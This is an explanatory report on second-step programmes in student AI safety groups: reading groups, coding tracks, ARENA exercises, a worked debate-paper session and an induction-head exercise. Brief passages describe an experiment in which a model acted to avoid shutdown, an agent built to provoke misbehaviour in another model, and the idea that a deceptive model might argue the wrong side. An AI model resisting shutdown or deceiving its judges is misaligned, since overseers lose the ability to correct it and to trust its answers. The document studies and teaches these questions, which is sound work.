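# Advanced technical reading groups and workshops run by student AI safety groups

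## What comes after the introductory fellowship

A student AI safety group is a university club, run mainly by students, that works to reduce risks from advanced AI. MIT AI Alignment (MAIA), for example, has more than 300 active members. It runs courses, supports student research and hosts talks and workshops. Newcomers usually start with an introductory fellowship, a course of about eight weekly discussion meetings. Some groups then offer a harder second step, which can be a paper-reading group, a technical track built on coding or mathematics, or a workshop lasting a weekend or a couple of weeks. Organisers hope this second step will bring students close to doing research. They disagree about which format does this best, and most of the evidence comes from the people who run the programmes.

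### How many groups there are and who pays for them

The nonprofit Kairos has been the main backer of these groups since 2025, when it took over funding student organisers from Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving. Kairos funds the groups through the Pathfinder Fellowship, a programme for organisers. At its launch, the programme offered each group an initial $500, then a budget for costs such as meals and rooms. Graduate student organisers can apply for a stipend. According to *Start an AI safety group with the Pathfinder Fellowship*, each fellow also gets advice from someone who has typically organised a university group for at least a year.

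In autumn 2025 Kairos had 65 Pathfinder fellows at 51 universities in 11 countries. A year later the programme had grown from an original 15 organisers a semester to more than 100, according to its funding announcement (Kairos, 2026). The number of groups is less certain. *Head of Groups*, a Kairos job description from September 2026, gives nearly 100, but a Kairos hiring post from the previous autumn used the same words, so the figure may be a year old. An earlier estimate of about 70 comes from *AI safety university organizing*, a guide based on the opinions of organisers from 13 groups. Coverage is patchy even in the United States, where Chin and Rodskog (2026) found groups at only 37 of the top 100 universities (*Help us launch AI safety university groups by referring potential founders*).

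In 2026, Kairos received $50 million over two years from Coefficient Giving to fund all its work, including research fellowships, career workshops and a planned incubator for new organisations. Kairos gives a figure of $9.5 million over two years for student groups, compared with about $1.4 million in grants it had made by autumn 2025. Split evenly among 100 groups, $9.5 million would be about $47,500 per group per year, or less if some of it pays for Kairos staff. That would be enough for a group to hire a teaching assistant or rent computing time for a coding course.

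### What the introductory fellowship teaches

The MIT fellowship takes two hours a week for eight weeks. MAIA's *Get Involved* describes sections of about ten students with two facilitators, a free dinner, and no work between meetings. The seminar described in Purdue University's *AI Safety Purdue Hosting 8-week course* (2026) takes less time, with half an hour of reading and an hour of discussion each week. AISST, the Harvard group, expects students in its *Introductory Technical AI Safety Fellowship* to know the basic concepts of machine learning, whereas the MIT fellowship requires no background.

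MAIA's *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026) covers, in order, forecasts of AI progress, how training can give a system the wrong goal, scenarios of serious harm, technical remedies, law and policy, and careers. Two of the technical remedies need explaining here because they recur throughout the second-step programmes.

The first is mechanistic interpretability, the study of which computations inside a neural network produce its behaviour. A neural network is a program made up of a very large set of numbers, often billions in a modern language model, which an automatic training process adjusts until the outputs are good. Nobody wrote it line by line, so its developers can look at every number and still not know how it arrives at an answer. A researcher might look for the part of a language model that tracks who is speaking in a story, switch it off, and check whether the model starts to mix up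 the speakers.

Scalable oversight covers methods that let people judge AI work they cannot reliably check on their own. Suppose a model writes 50,000 lines of code overnight and the person who asked for it has one hour to decide whether to use it. One proposed method is debate, in which one AI system argues that the code is sound and another argues that it is not. Each points to particular lines, and the person judges the argument instead of reading all the code.

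In the MAIA syllabus, interpretability shares a unit with model testing, and scalable oversight shares another with methods for containing models that may be untrustworthy. A graduate has therefore spent perhaps an hour discussing interpretability and another discussing scalable oversight. One participant's published notes from a Columbia fellowship (pranmod01, 2025) show a full week on each topic, but that is still only one meeting.

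The typical graduate has not written any code either, largely because organisers chose to leave it out. When organisers voted on whether even introductory fellowships should include hands-on work such as coding, *AI safety university organizing* recorded 2.5 votes for and 7 against. Some of them had seen few participants finish take-home notebooks, documents that mix explanation with code for the learner to complete and run. The poll covered around 15 people, but its result fits the published syllabuses. AI Safety UCI, at the University of California, Irvine, presents its fellowship as a first step and an overview.

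Someone who finishes the introductory fellowship can follow a conversation about whether a model might deceive its evaluators and explain why that would matter. Unless they already had the skills, they cannot load a model and measure something inside it, and they will struggle to tell whether a paper's experiment supports its title. These gaps matter as soon as they apply for anything harder. *Roadmap through AI safety programs for early-career technical researchers* warns that many mentors assume knowledge of the material in ARENA, a month-long coding course on neural networks and interpretability.

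### Three formats for the second step

A paper-reading group takes the least time. Members meet every week or two to discuss recent research papers, often for an hour or two. The summer paper club at CAIAC, the Columbia group, meets for two hours on Saturdays and is led by members and alumni with research experience. It expects familiarity with ideas such as deep neural networks and reinforcement learning (training by reward), but invites technical students without that background to apply anyway. *F2025* (2025), a listing from the University of British Columbia's group, UBC AI Safety, announces a meeting every two weeks and shows 15 people at the first one. Nine went to a later session on mechanistic interpretability. Georgia Tech's AI Safety Initiative has looser entry requirements than Columbia and admits all levels to its weekly journal club, though it warns that some papers demand more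 technical depth.

Technical tracks add programming exercises, where students can find mistakes by running their code. The tracks last several weeks and require knowledge of Python or some machine learning. The best-documented example, CAIAC's *Advanced Technical Fellowship*, has a ninety-minute meeting and about three hours of independent work a week. Older students and graduate students lead it, and participants must be fluent in Python. AI Safety USC's *Advanced Track*, at the University of Southern California, is for members who have finished the introductory track. Students build a neural network that classifies images in the first week, and in the second they alter images to make such a classifier get them wrong. MIT's group runs the ARENA course for its members and hires teaching assistants for it.

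Workshops fit many hours of work into a few consecutive days. The MIT and Harvard groups hold a joint weekend retreat every semester, and past ones have included building a transformer (the type of network behind today's language models) from scratch and rerunning the experiments in published papers to check their results. AISST reports that students still in the introductory fellowship have taken part alongside members and met researchers from AI companies, so the entry requirements can be low. A bootcamp is a longer, full-time course of coding exercises that lasts days or weeks. MAIA hosts one with a local partner outside term time. It requires only comfort with Python and introductory linear algebra, and its teaching assistants have experience in machine learning and safety research. A similar bootcamp at Oxford lasts two weeks.

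Some students skip all of this, or leave it early, for a programme such as SPAR, which matches them with a mentor for a part-time remote research project.

### A yardstick for "research-level"

In this report, "research-level understanding" of a paper means being able to explain its claim and evidence, reproduce its central result, find its weak points, and design and run a useful next experiment. People use the phrase loosely, and this definition is the report's own, not a standard that the field has adopted.

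Suppose a small language model continues "The keys to the cabinet" with "are" and "The key to the cabinet" with "is". A paper claims that one component of the model, component 12, carries the information about whether the subject is singular or plural. The experiment used 1,000 such pairs of sentences. For each pair, component 12's output on the singular sentence replaced its output on the plural sentence, and nothing else was altered. The model switched from "are" to "is" in 800 pairs. The same swap with any other component changed the verb in fewer than 50.

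A student who can explain this result, not just repeat it, understands what the swap shows. The swap changes the answer, so the model must be using the information that component 12 carries. A difference in the component's behavior on singular and plural sentences would show only that the information is present there, and networks contain plenty of information that doesn't affect the answer. The student will also limit the claim to one model and one sentence pattern.

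To reproduce the result, the student writes the sentence pairs, loads the model, writes the code that records and inserts the outputs, and checks whether the count is near 800. If it is 300, they find out why. Perhaps the code inserts the output at the wrong word. None of this requires a new idea, but it does require programming that an introductory fellowship does not teach.

The weak point is the choice of sentences, because the subject is the second word in all of them. Component 12 might carry the grammatical number of whatever noun comes second, even if it isn't the subject, and 1,000 pairs with the same structure can't distinguish the two explanations. A close reader would also ask about the 200 pairs in which nothing switched.

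Given that criticism, a good next experiment is to repeat the swap with "The cabinet's keys" and "The cabinet's key", where the subject changes but the second word stays the same. If component 12 tracks the subject, the swap should still turn "are" into "is". If it tracks the second word, the swap should do nothing, because the component's output carries the same grammatical number in both runs. A null result could also mean that some other component handles possessives, so a careful student would plan the follow-up test in advance. All of this might take an afternoon. Rerunning the original experiment on 10,000 pairs would take about as much effort and teach the student almost nothing. Seeing that difference beforehand is a small example of research taste, the skill of judging which questions and experiments are worth the time.

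A student can have one of these abilities without the others. One might explain the result and spot the problem with the second word without writing any code, while another might reproduce the 800 switches perfectly and never notice the problem. The choice of format matters because discussion and coding train different abilities, and neither automatically leads to an experiment of the student's own.

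### What "without faculty guidance" can mean

Claims about how far students get without faculty are hard to assess, because the phrase runs together three situations.

Some programmes have no professor but do have an experienced researcher in the room, such as a late-stage doctoral student, an alumnus who now works in the field, or a hired teaching assistant with publications. The bootcamp at MIT is close to this, and the Columbia paper club probably is too. Students there might get more detailed advice than a busy professor would give. If such a programme does well, that is evidence that the teacher need not be a professor, but only weak evidence about what students can do by themselves.

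Other groups have no experienced researcher. The leader is a near-peer teacher, a student only slightly ahead of the others, who may have finished the same fellowship a year before. At Purdue University, for instance, senior club members lead the seminar, and the announcement does not require them to have done research. Funding from Kairos does not by itself bring in a researcher. *Start an AI safety group with the Pathfinder Fellowship* requires organisers' advisers to have experience running a group but does not mention research experience.

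Sometimes there is no teacher, and a student works through notebooks alone or a few beginners meet to discuss a paper that none of them fully understands. New groups often start out close to this. According to Chin and Rodskog, their founders have to trust their own knowledge enough to lead, usually alone.

Faculty take part in some groups. AI Safety USC's *Curriculums* announces a reading group that graduate students lead with a professor, Willie Neiswanger, and that aims to publish at top conferences. *AI Interpretability* (Fithian, Holliday and Richardson, 2026) describes a graduate reading group at Berkeley that two professors and a doctoral student organise. Members take turns presenting, and a limited number can earn course credit by attending regularly and completing a group project. Results from groups like these should be counted separately from results that students achieved without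 faculty.

Professors who attend a group's sessions aren't necessarily there to teach. In a comment on *AI safety university organizing*, an organiser at the University of Buenos Aires mentioned a physics professor who came to most sessions as a participant. She had joined to learn how to reduce bias in her own research.

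## The case for reading papers together

A paper-reading group is the easiest second step to start without a professor. It needs a room, some papers and somebody to send reminders. Nobody has to write exercises, hire a teaching assistant or rent computing time. Princeton's student group describes its whole format on one web page, *Advanced Reading Group*, apparently from early 2024. Each week, members choose a paper from a list, read it individually for about 45 minutes, and discuss it for the rest of an hour and a half. A template version of the page has blanks for the paper list, suggestion form and application link, so other groups can copy the format by filling them in. A meeting of eight students takes twelve hours of their combined time, and most of the money spent goes to food.

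A reading group can also discuss new research within weeks of its release. Students can discuss a paper as soon as it appears, whereas someone has to write and test a coding exercise first. *AI Safety Evals Reading Group*, the schedule of a weekly online group that is not student-run, lists a meeting on August 11, 2026 about a paper that came out on July 16. In *Role-Playing Paper-Reading Seminars*, Jacobson and Raffel (2021) similarly argue for teaching graduate computer science this way because topics close to the frontier may have no textbook, which leaves papers as the main source.

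The best argument for reading papers together is that other people can catch your mistakes. Someone reading alone can misunderstand an experiment and carry on, because the rest of the paper may not contradict the misunderstanding. For example, in an experiment where two AI models argue over a question about a short story, in front of a judge who has not read it, a hurried reader might assume that the judge has. The accuracy figures will still look sensible, and the reader will come away believing that debate helps people weigh evidence they already have. In a group, that reader says "so the judge checks the quote against the story", and within ten seconds someone answers that the judge never gets the story. This depends on at least one person having read the paper properly and being willing to speak up.

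### Harvard and MIT in 2022

The format's best-known success is from autumn 2022, when about 15 Harvard and MIT students who had been reading alignment papers together weekly built two large organisations in three months. By then, according to the organisers' *Update on Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment*, more than 230 people had applied to the introductory fellowship, about 130 had enrolled in 13 weekly sections, and about 60 were still attending. The groups had also opened an office at Harvard, matched 20 students with research mentors and held two retreats.

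Most of that growth was introductory. A much smaller part, a reading group at MIT on the science of deep learning, bears on the second step. Eric Michaud organised it, and it had around eight active participants. The organisers had hoped it would attract newcomers, which it did not do especially well, but they found it good for keeping experienced members involved and for generating research ideas. This is some of the most direct evidence that a student reading group can reach the last part of research-level understanding, identifying the useful next experiment. The evidence is thin, because it is the organisers' own impression and they did not report what the ideas were or whether anyone tested them.

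The organisers also listed as a mistake focusing too much on introductory programmes, at the expense of advanced reading groups and machine-learning practice. The MIT group did not run advanced meetings for its committed members until late in the term, and the organisers believed that this kept it from forming a community like Harvard's. In the comments, one organiser admitted that the group offered full members little besides a weekly meeting and the retreats.

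All but one of the people who led the 2022 reading groups had done research on their group's topic. Most were doctoral students, and others had finished their doctorates or worked as full-time researchers. The organisers credited these facilitators with better discussions. The groups therefore show what can happen without a professor when experts are present, and Boston has unusually many such people. An organiser of the new group at the University of Southern California, who had no comparable experts, asked in the comments how to run the general reading meetings. The reply was that the Harvard format mostly suited people who already had the background, and that a group without such people would do better with more structure.

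MIT lacked advanced meetings in 2022, but MAIA now holds weekly discussions of current research for its members, who must have finished the introductory fellowship or have equivalent experience. The membership application takes about an hour and has a technical portion. MAIA counts 43 papers by members and alumni, but that total covers everything they have written, so it can't show how much the discussions contributed. At Harvard, AISST still wants the leaders of its introductory sections to have research experience, though they now include older undergraduates as well as graduate students.

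### Choices in the format

Organisers first have to decide whether members read during the meeting or beforehand. The Harvard and MIT groups lengthened their meetings to include the reading, provided food, and alternated reading with discussion. The organisers thought this improved comprehension a lot, possibly because people no longer rushed through the material at the last minute, and improved discussion because the text was fresh. In *Summer AI Safety Intro Fellowships in Boston and Online*, the Harvard group offered two-hour in-person meetings with all reading included, and one-hour online meetings with about an hour of reading beforehand. Both formats take about two hours, but only the in-person one ensures that everyone has done the reading.

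The drawback is that 45 minutes is short for a research paper, so a group that reads only in the meeting will rarely get to the appendices, where the awkward details often are. Reading beforehand leaves time for them, if people do it. UBC AI Safety recommended a short primer as preparation for its session on scalable oversight. A primer is enough to follow the conversation, but a group that reads nothing else is discussing someone else's interpretation of the papers.

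Someone also has to pick the papers. The Carnegie AI Safety Initiative's *AI Alignment Reading Group* (2025) set out an eight-week programme, with scalable oversight in one meeting and mechanistic interpretability in another. In 2022, the Harvard members usually read whatever somebody in the group chat was keen on that week, often something only days old. The organiser who described this method did not think it especially good and said they had been lucky. Raffel let his students at the University of North Carolina vote on a long list and later called it a mistake, because some of the winning papers overlapped. The Princeton group chooses each week from a list that the organisers maintain and members can add to. This seems the best compromise, because it leaves room for new work and gives someone a chance to notice when two papers overlap.

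It is harder to decide whether to have a presenter. At Durham, according to *Our Programs*, anyone can suggest a paper and present it briefly before the group discusses it. The Berkeley group that Fithian and colleagues organise gives the presenter 45 minutes of a 90-minute meeting. Presenting is hard to fake, so the presenter usually learns the paper, but the others may not. Jacobson and Raffel describe how this goes wrong in graduate seminars. The audience stops paying attention, the instructor responds by requiring questions, and students discover that "How efficient is this method?" works for almost any paper, whether or not they have read it. Presenters notice that nobody is listening closely and put less into their summaries.

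Their solution is to have all the students read the same paper, with each taking one of seven rotating roles. The Scientific Peer Reviewer writes a full conference review and recommends acceptance or rejection. The Archaeologist finds one older paper that influenced this one and one newer paper that cites it. The Academic Researcher proposes a follow-up project that would be impossible without the paper, and the Hacker programs a simplified version of the method on a small problem. The other three roles are pitching a product based on the paper, looking into an author's background, and assessing the paper's effects on society.

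These roles appeal to a student safety group because they cover parts of research-level understanding that ordinary discussion can leave out. The reviewer has to find weak points, the hacker has to get something running, and the researcher has to propose follow-up work. Jacobson and Raffel report that the discussions went much deeper than in ordinary seminars and that their students liked the format. However, they had tried it in only four courses, and they warn that graduate students who choose an advanced seminar are not typical. Raffel's students also told him they wanted to hear his own opinion of the papers more often, and a group without an experienced researcher can't offer that kind of opinion.

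The seven roles are also hard to fill in a club. The hacker's job takes so much longer than the others that it counted double towards the mark, but clubs don't give marks. Attendance is unpredictable too. UBC AI Safety drew 15 people to its first session, five to its third, on evaluations, and seven to the one on scalable oversight. Seven roles are too many for meetings that small. A University of Washington course, described in *Discussions*, uses only four, which would suit a small club better: a reviewer in favour of the paper, a reviewer against it, an archaeologist and a discussion leader. Bristol's technical reading group covers the programming in lab sessions held alongside the papers.

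The last choice is whom to admit. Princeton assumes prior knowledge of machine learning but does not require its own introductory seminar. Bristol asks for some mathematics and computer science. Durham prefers some prior knowledge but takes people from any background. The Columbia paper club has an application, yet CAIAC moved its summer meetings off campus partly so that people from outside the university could join. Requiring background knowledge lets the discussion start with the experiment instead of with what a neural network is, but it could leave a group of five with too few people to continue. UBC AI Safety admits anyone and offers a preparation document to those who are unsure of their background. That looks like the right choice for a small club, especially since explaining a method to a newcomer is a fair test of whether existing members understand it.

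### Two hours on one debate paper

The example below shows what a good session can do and where it is likely to fall short. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues tested debate as a method of scalable oversight. The models are long out of date, but the design is still worth learning because researchers describe later experiments by how they differ from it. A group could spend two hours on the paper as follows, borrowing the silent reading from Harvard.

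The group spends the first ten minutes on dinner and the question of how a person can supervise an AI system that knows more than they do. The leader then hands out only the methods section, because the abstract would reveal the results. Everyone reads in silence until minute 40.

The leader then draws a name, and that person explains the experiment without looking at the page. Two AI models read a science-fiction story of several thousand words and are given a hard question about it with two possible answers, one of them right. Each model argues for a different answer over three rounds, in at most 150 words per round. They can quote the story, and a tool marks a quotation as verified if it matches the text exactly. A judge, either a person or another model, then picks an answer after seeing the question, the two answers and the transcript of the debate, but not the story.

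Somebody should now ask whether the judge can tell if a debater has quoted a real sentence out of context. The judge usually can't unless the opponent points it out, because the tool checks only the wording. Anyone who assumed the judge could look up the context will learn from this discussion that the judge can't.

The explanation also has to cover the comparison conditions. In the "naive" condition, judges see only the question and the two options before answering. In "consultancy", a single model that has read the story argues for one answer while a judge asks it questions.

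At minute 55, everyone writes down how accurate they expect human judges to be with no help, with one adviser and with two debaters, and how confident they are in each prediction. At minute 65, the leader shows the results.

| What the judge gets | Human judges | Model judges |
|---|---|---|
| Question and two answers only | 60% | 48% |
| The same, plus one adviser | 78% | 54% |
| The same, plus two debaters | 88% | 76% |
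| The whole story | about 89%, from an earlier study | 92.5% |

The discussion should be about which baseline to subtract from the 88% accuracy that people will remember. A coin toss would score 50%. Compared with having no help, debate raised human judges' accuracy by 28 points, but a single adviser had already raised it by 18. Most of the gain may therefore come from hearing from anyone who has read the story. The other 10 points come from adding an opponent, the defining feature of debate. For model judges, the adviser added 6 points and debate added another 22.

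A careful group of beginners could get this far, but they would probably not ask why the adviser did so badly. Khan and colleagues ran consultancy once for each answer, so they told the adviser to argue for the wrong answer half the time. A judge who always believed the adviser would therefore score 50%. This is clearly stated in the methods section, but it is easy to miss because "one expert advises the judge" sounds like ordinary advice. It leaves open whether debate would still win if the adviser could choose which answer to defend.

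An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on how often the adviser picks the right answer. Suppose that judges are right 95% of the time when the adviser defends the right answer and 61% of the time when it defends the wrong one. The average is 78%, as in the experiment. If the adviser instead chooses which answer to defend and picks the right one 92% of the time, about as often as the model judge that had the whole story, the judges' accuracy is 0.92 × 95 + 0.08 × 61, or about 92%, which is higher than with debate. If it picks the right answer only 75% of the time, their accuracy is 86.5%, slightly lower than with debate. We can't tell from the published figures which of these is closer to the truth.

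Roger (2024) made this criticism in *Open consultancy* soon after the experiment. He gave a 70% probability that an adviser free to choose its side would beat debate on the same set of stories, provided that researchers had trained it to be convincing. A deceptive model might choose the wrong side on purpose, but Roger argued that training for convincingness pushes even a deceptive model towards the truth, as long as the truth is easier to argue for. One reply under the post rejected that condition, arguing that a lone adviser could make a plausible case that the square root of 3 is rational, or that it is irrational, and a judge who knew no mathematics might accept either. On this view, the judge has something to compare only when both cases are presented together. This disagreement between specialists is worth 15 minutes of discussion, up to minute 95.

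For the next 20 minutes, two members report on later developments, using papers they read beforehand. One topic is the effect of hiding the story from the judge. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reports that when the judge is not missing any information, debate does not significantly outperform asking the weak model judge directly.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) also used no hidden text. Its 507 human participants judged claims about unfamiliar science and technology, such as mirror life, and recorded an answer and a confidence level before and after a debate or advice from a single adviser. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate. With a single adviser, it barely changed, going from 51.25% to 48.75%. The baseline is the judges' own first answers, whose accuracy was low partly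 because the researchers had arranged for about half of the judges to start from a false belief. Results for model judges were mixed. The single adviser also had to defend an assigned answer, so the experiment doesn't answer Roger's question.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) come closer to answering it in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. They note that consultancy can be "artificially weak" when the adviser must defend an answer it would not endorse, so they let one model propose its own answer and a second model agree or disagree with it. The tasks were programming problems and logic puzzles, and all the judges were models. In three of five pairings of a strong model with a weaker judge, adding the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points, on a measure that gives equal weight to spotting right and wrong answers. In the other two, it made no difference. The critic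 helped when it was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked its claims instead of just summarising them. Nearly all of the improvement came from the critic's opening statement, and the rebuttals added nothing measurable.

In the last five minutes, everyone writes down one experiment they would run next. Repeating the 2024 trial with human judges and an adviser that picks its own side would be a good choice, but repeating it with more stories would be a weak one.

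### When talk passes for understanding

The obvious objection to reading papers together is that people can sound as if they understand a paper when they don't. Someone who has picked up the terms "scalable oversight", "judge" and "baseline" can keep up a good conversation for an hour. The others understand the paper no better, so they can't tell, and everyone leaves satisfied. Coding has an advantage here, because it is hard to hide that a program doesn't work.

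Supporters of reading groups can answer that this is a fault of open discussion, and that presenting and written predictions fix much of it. A member who has to explain the debate experiment from memory will get stuck at the part they skipped, and drawing the presenter's name on the day means everybody has to be ready. Written predictions also reveal what quieter members have misunderstood. Someone who thinks the judges have read the story will probably predict that they get about 90% of answers right without help, and the published figure of 60% will show that member that they have misunderstood the design. Because the paper supplies the answers, a group of beginners can check its predictions without an expert.

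Writing answers down before anyone speaks also protects them from the influence of the most confident person in the room. Carro and colleagues tried several ways of combining judges' answers and found that a weighted vote was the most accurate for human judges, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Judging a debate between AI models differs from discussing a paper over dinner, but the procedure is easy to copy. A group can collect answers to the same questions again at the end of the meeting to see who changed their mind and how.

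The reply holds for only part of what research requires. Presenting tests whether students can explain the experiment, and predicting the results tests whether they understand its design. Neither shows that they could load the models and run it, which takes a lab session or a student in the hacker role. Predictions also expose only the mistakes that the results contradict. A group could predict all three human accuracy figures to within a point and still never ask why the adviser had to argue for the wrong answer half the time. An experienced researcher would probably raise that question. A group without one can at least have someone bring a newer paper that cites the first, as the archaeologist does in Jacobson and Raffel's format, because later researchers often have to explain what was wrong with the earlier baseline to justify their own.

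## The case for technical tracks built on coding

Programming a method makes students settle questions that a discussion of it might never reach. Attention, the step in which a transformer uses earlier words to interpret the current one, can be described in one sentence, but a student who programs it has to decide, for example, whether a word may also use the words that come after it. In a model like GPT-2 it may not, because during training the next word is the answer, and a network with access to the answer will copy it instead of learning to predict. Students who forget this rule will see the training error drop to almost nothing, then get nonsense when they use the model to write a sentence. Finding the mistake teaches them what the rule is for.

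Supporters of technical tracks argue that students understand a method once they have built it. Coding exercises can also come with automatic tests, so students find out within seconds whether their code gives the right answer. Once an expert has written an exercise and its tests, any club can use them without an expert in the room.

This matters most for groups that have no mentors. *How to upskill in AI Safety after AGISF*, an older post by ojorgensen, ranked studying with a mentor above studying with peers, and put working alone far below both. It tentatively added that a mentor seems less important for some engineering work than for acquiring research taste. That is one person's opinion, but one reason to believe it is that tests can do part of a mentor's job in checking whether code works, though not in judging whether an experiment was worth running.

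### Columbia's fellowship and other weekly tracks

CAIAC runs its eight-week Advanced Technical Fellowship every semester. Participants spend ninety minutes in a meeting and three hours working independently each week, for a total of 36 hours. The topics include building neural networks from scratch, mechanistic interpretability, and evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do and how it behaves. The club provides the computing time. There is no professor, but participants can ask questions of the student leaders, who have done research in AI safety.

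CAIAC intends the course mainly for people who have just finished its introductory technical fellowship, which sets no homework. Applicants should be fluent in Python but need not have used PyTorch, the Python library most researchers use to build neural networks. CAIAC sends people who already know PyTorch well and have research experience to its research groups or to full membership. The course therefore serves a fairly narrow group of students who can program but have never trained a neural network.

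Columbia EA, a student group in the effective altruism movement, asked more of participants in an earlier summer course at the same university. It wanted them to know linear algebra, multivariable calculus, probability and the basics of neural networks, and to have taken an introductory safety course. The group planned one three-hour meeting a week for reading about and discussing a topic chosen the week before, sometimes with exercises.

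At the University of Southern California, AI Safety USC moves students on from image classifiers in the third week, when they download and run GPT-2, a small transformer language model that OpenAI released in 2019. They then train it further on film reviews, and in the fifth week they study attention, the central part of a transformer. This order gets students running a language model early, but they use it for two weeks before they learn how it works.

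Other student groups use or recommend ARENA, the course that MIT's group runs for its members. NAISI's *Nottingham's Student-Run AI Safety Group* describes the group's technical sessions as partly based on ARENA, and BAISC's *University of Bristol's Student-Run AI Safety Group* names it as one of two sources. At Columbia, CAIAC's *Technical Resources* lists the course as highly recommended.

### What is in the ARENA curriculum

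ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, is a full-time bootcamp of four to five weeks in London. Its organisers put all the exercises online for free. Kaieda (2026), in *I tried out "ARENA," a free curriculum for learning AI safety*, listed 33 sets of exercises in five chapters as of August 2026.

| Chapter | Subjects | Sets |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Fundamentals | PyTorch, image networks, how training works | 6 |
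| 1. Transformer interpretability | Building a transformer, then analysing what happens inside it | 12 |
| 2. Reinforcement learning | Training by reward, including training on human feedback | 5 |
| 3. Evaluations | Writing tests for models, building AI agents, containing untrustworthy models | 5 |
| 4. Alignment science | Producing and explaining bad behaviour in models | 5 |

Each set of exercises is a notebook. A typical exercise names a function, describes its inputs and expected output, and leaves the body blank. The student writes the body and runs a test. If the test fails, they can open a hint, try again, and finally look at the solution. *How to work through the ARENA program on your own*, a 2025 guide by a graduate of the bootcamp, recommends taking only the missing piece from the solution and then closing it. The notebooks also rate exercises by importance and difficulty, and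 the guide recommends skipping unimportant exercises but not hard ones.

Writing a notebook takes an expert a lot of work. According to *How ARENA course material gets made*, the writer starts from existing code where possible, reproduces the main results of a paper, and writes down explanations of anything confusing. The writer then cuts the finished code into exercises that each test one idea. Places where the writer got stuck become hints, and each section ends with a result such as a graph, because passing a test is not very satisfying by itself. Students therefore get help with many of the mistakes a competent person makes on a first attempt, but they would need a teaching assistant for mistakes the writer didn't foresee.

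In February 2026, ARENA's founder, Callum McDougall, announced eight new sets for the curriculum in *New ARENA material*, each with one or two days of work. In one, students train linear probes, simple classifiers that use a model's internal numbers to determine, for instance, whether a statement the model is processing is true. Another covers attribution graphs, which map the internal features that contributed to an output and the connections between them. Students write code to build and trim these graphs before using a ready-made library.

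Five of the new sets make up the alignment science chapter. One deals with an experiment in which a model took steps to avoid being switched off before finishing its tasks. Students change details of the set-up to find out whether the model was resisting or had a more innocent reason, such as misunderstanding its instructions. In another, they build an AI agent that talks to a second model and tries to provoke bad behaviour. ARENA taught the new material at its bootcamp in May and June.

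These additions address part of an earlier complaint. The 2025 guide pointed out that ARENA, despite having "alignment" in its name, had almost nothing on how to align an AI system and nothing on scalable oversight or controlling untrustworthy models. ARENA has since added material on control, but Kaieda's list of subjects still doesn't include scalable oversight. Students who want more than the introductory hour on that topic will probably need a reading group.

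### Looking for an induction head

An exercise on attention heads in the interpretability chapter shows how much a student can learn from a small experiment. Attention heads move information from earlier positions in a text to the current one. The smallest version of GPT-2 has 144 of them, 12 in each of 12 layers. At every position, a head divides a total weight of 1 among the current and earlier positions, and it copies information mainly from the positions with the most weight.

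An induction head is an attention head that continues a repeated sequence. If a story has mentioned a "violet bicycle" and the word "violet" comes up again, an induction head raises the probability that "bicycle" comes next. Students have to find which heads do this. *Opening the box*, part of the unofficial study plan ARENA in 12 Weeks, describes the search, first in a two-layer model and then in GPT-2.

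The student draws 50 tokens (words or pieces of words) at random from GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257, repeats them in the same order, and runs the model on all 100. The random sequence has no meaning or grammar for the model to use, so repetition is the only pattern. The model can't have memorised it, because the student has just generated it.

The loss measures how badly the model predicted each token. If the model gave the correct token a probability *p*, the loss is −ln *p*, which is 0 when *p* is 1 and grows as *p* shrinks. A model that gives all 50,257 tokens in its vocabulary the same probability has a loss of ln 50,257, or about 10.8, on every token.

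No model can do better than that on average, because every token is equally likely to come next. Giving some tokens more probability leaves less for the others, and the added loss on those outweighs the reduction on the rest. With four tokens, for example, equal probabilities of 25% give a loss of ln 4, or 1.39. A model that puts 70% on one token and 10% on each of the others has a loss of 0.36 a quarter of the time and 2.30 the rest of the time, which averages 1.82. In general, with *N* equally likely tokens, the average loss is −(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*ⱼ. Because the probabilities must add up to 1, this is smallest when they are all 1/*N*.

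GPT-2 was trained on real text and assigns higher probability to tokens that are common in it, so its average on the first half will be above 10.8. The average for a single list of 50 could be slightly lower by chance.

The token at position 51 is as hard to predict as the first 50, because nothing indicates that the list is about to repeat. After that, the model can look up each answer in the first copy. If it gives the correct token a probability of 90%, the loss on that token is 0.11. With 49 such predictions and one bad one at position 51, the average loss over the second 50 tokens would be about 0.3.

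Suppose the model is at position 60 and has to predict the token at position 61. Position 60 holds the same token as position 10, because the list repeats after 50 tokens. The token that followed it the first time is at position 11, so an induction head at position 60 should attend to position 11, which is 49 positions back. For any position *i* in the second copy, the earlier match is at *i* − 50 and the token after it is at *i* − 49. The software that students use adds a special token at the start of the text, which moves every position along by one but leaves the distance at 49, and a student who can explain why has understood the idea.

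A single head would have trouble with this because it finds positions by matching content. The content that matches position 60 is at position 10, but the token to copy is at position 11. The model therefore uses two heads. The first, in an earlier layer, copies a record of each token to the position after it, so position 11 now holds a record of the token at position 10. The induction head, in a later layer, compares the current token with these records, finds the match at position 11, and copies the token there.

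To find induction heads, the student writes a function that calculates the average weight each head puts on the token 49 positions back, across the second copy. A head that spread its weight evenly would score between 0.01 and 0.02. COAI Research's tutorial *Induction Heads* runs the same kind of search on another model, where the top two heads score 0.89.

This function also shows why tests are useful. The weights are in a square table, with rows for the position doing the reading and columns for the position it reads from. Because the table is square, a student who mixes up rows and columns will get no error message. The function will look up the weight that each position gives to a later one, which is always zero, and the student could conclude that GPT-2 has no induction heads. A test that compares the output with a known answer catches this mistake.

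A high score shows where a head attends, but the model might not depend on that head. The student therefore sets the head's output to zero and measures the loss on the second copy again, then does the same with a low-scoring head for comparison. Suppose the loss is 0.3 with the model intact, 2.5 without the high-scoring head, and 0.3 without the low-scoring one. That would be good evidence that the first head matters. The method is blunt, because the model may never encounter an output of exactly zero in normal use, and the zero could itself harm the model's predictions. Later exercises instead replace the output with one from a matching sentence, as described earlier for component 12.

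### What the exercise trains and what it leaves out

This exercise best develops the first of the four abilities that make up research-level understanding, explaining the claim and the evidence. A student who has worked out the 49 and run the comparison can explain what an induction head does and how we know.

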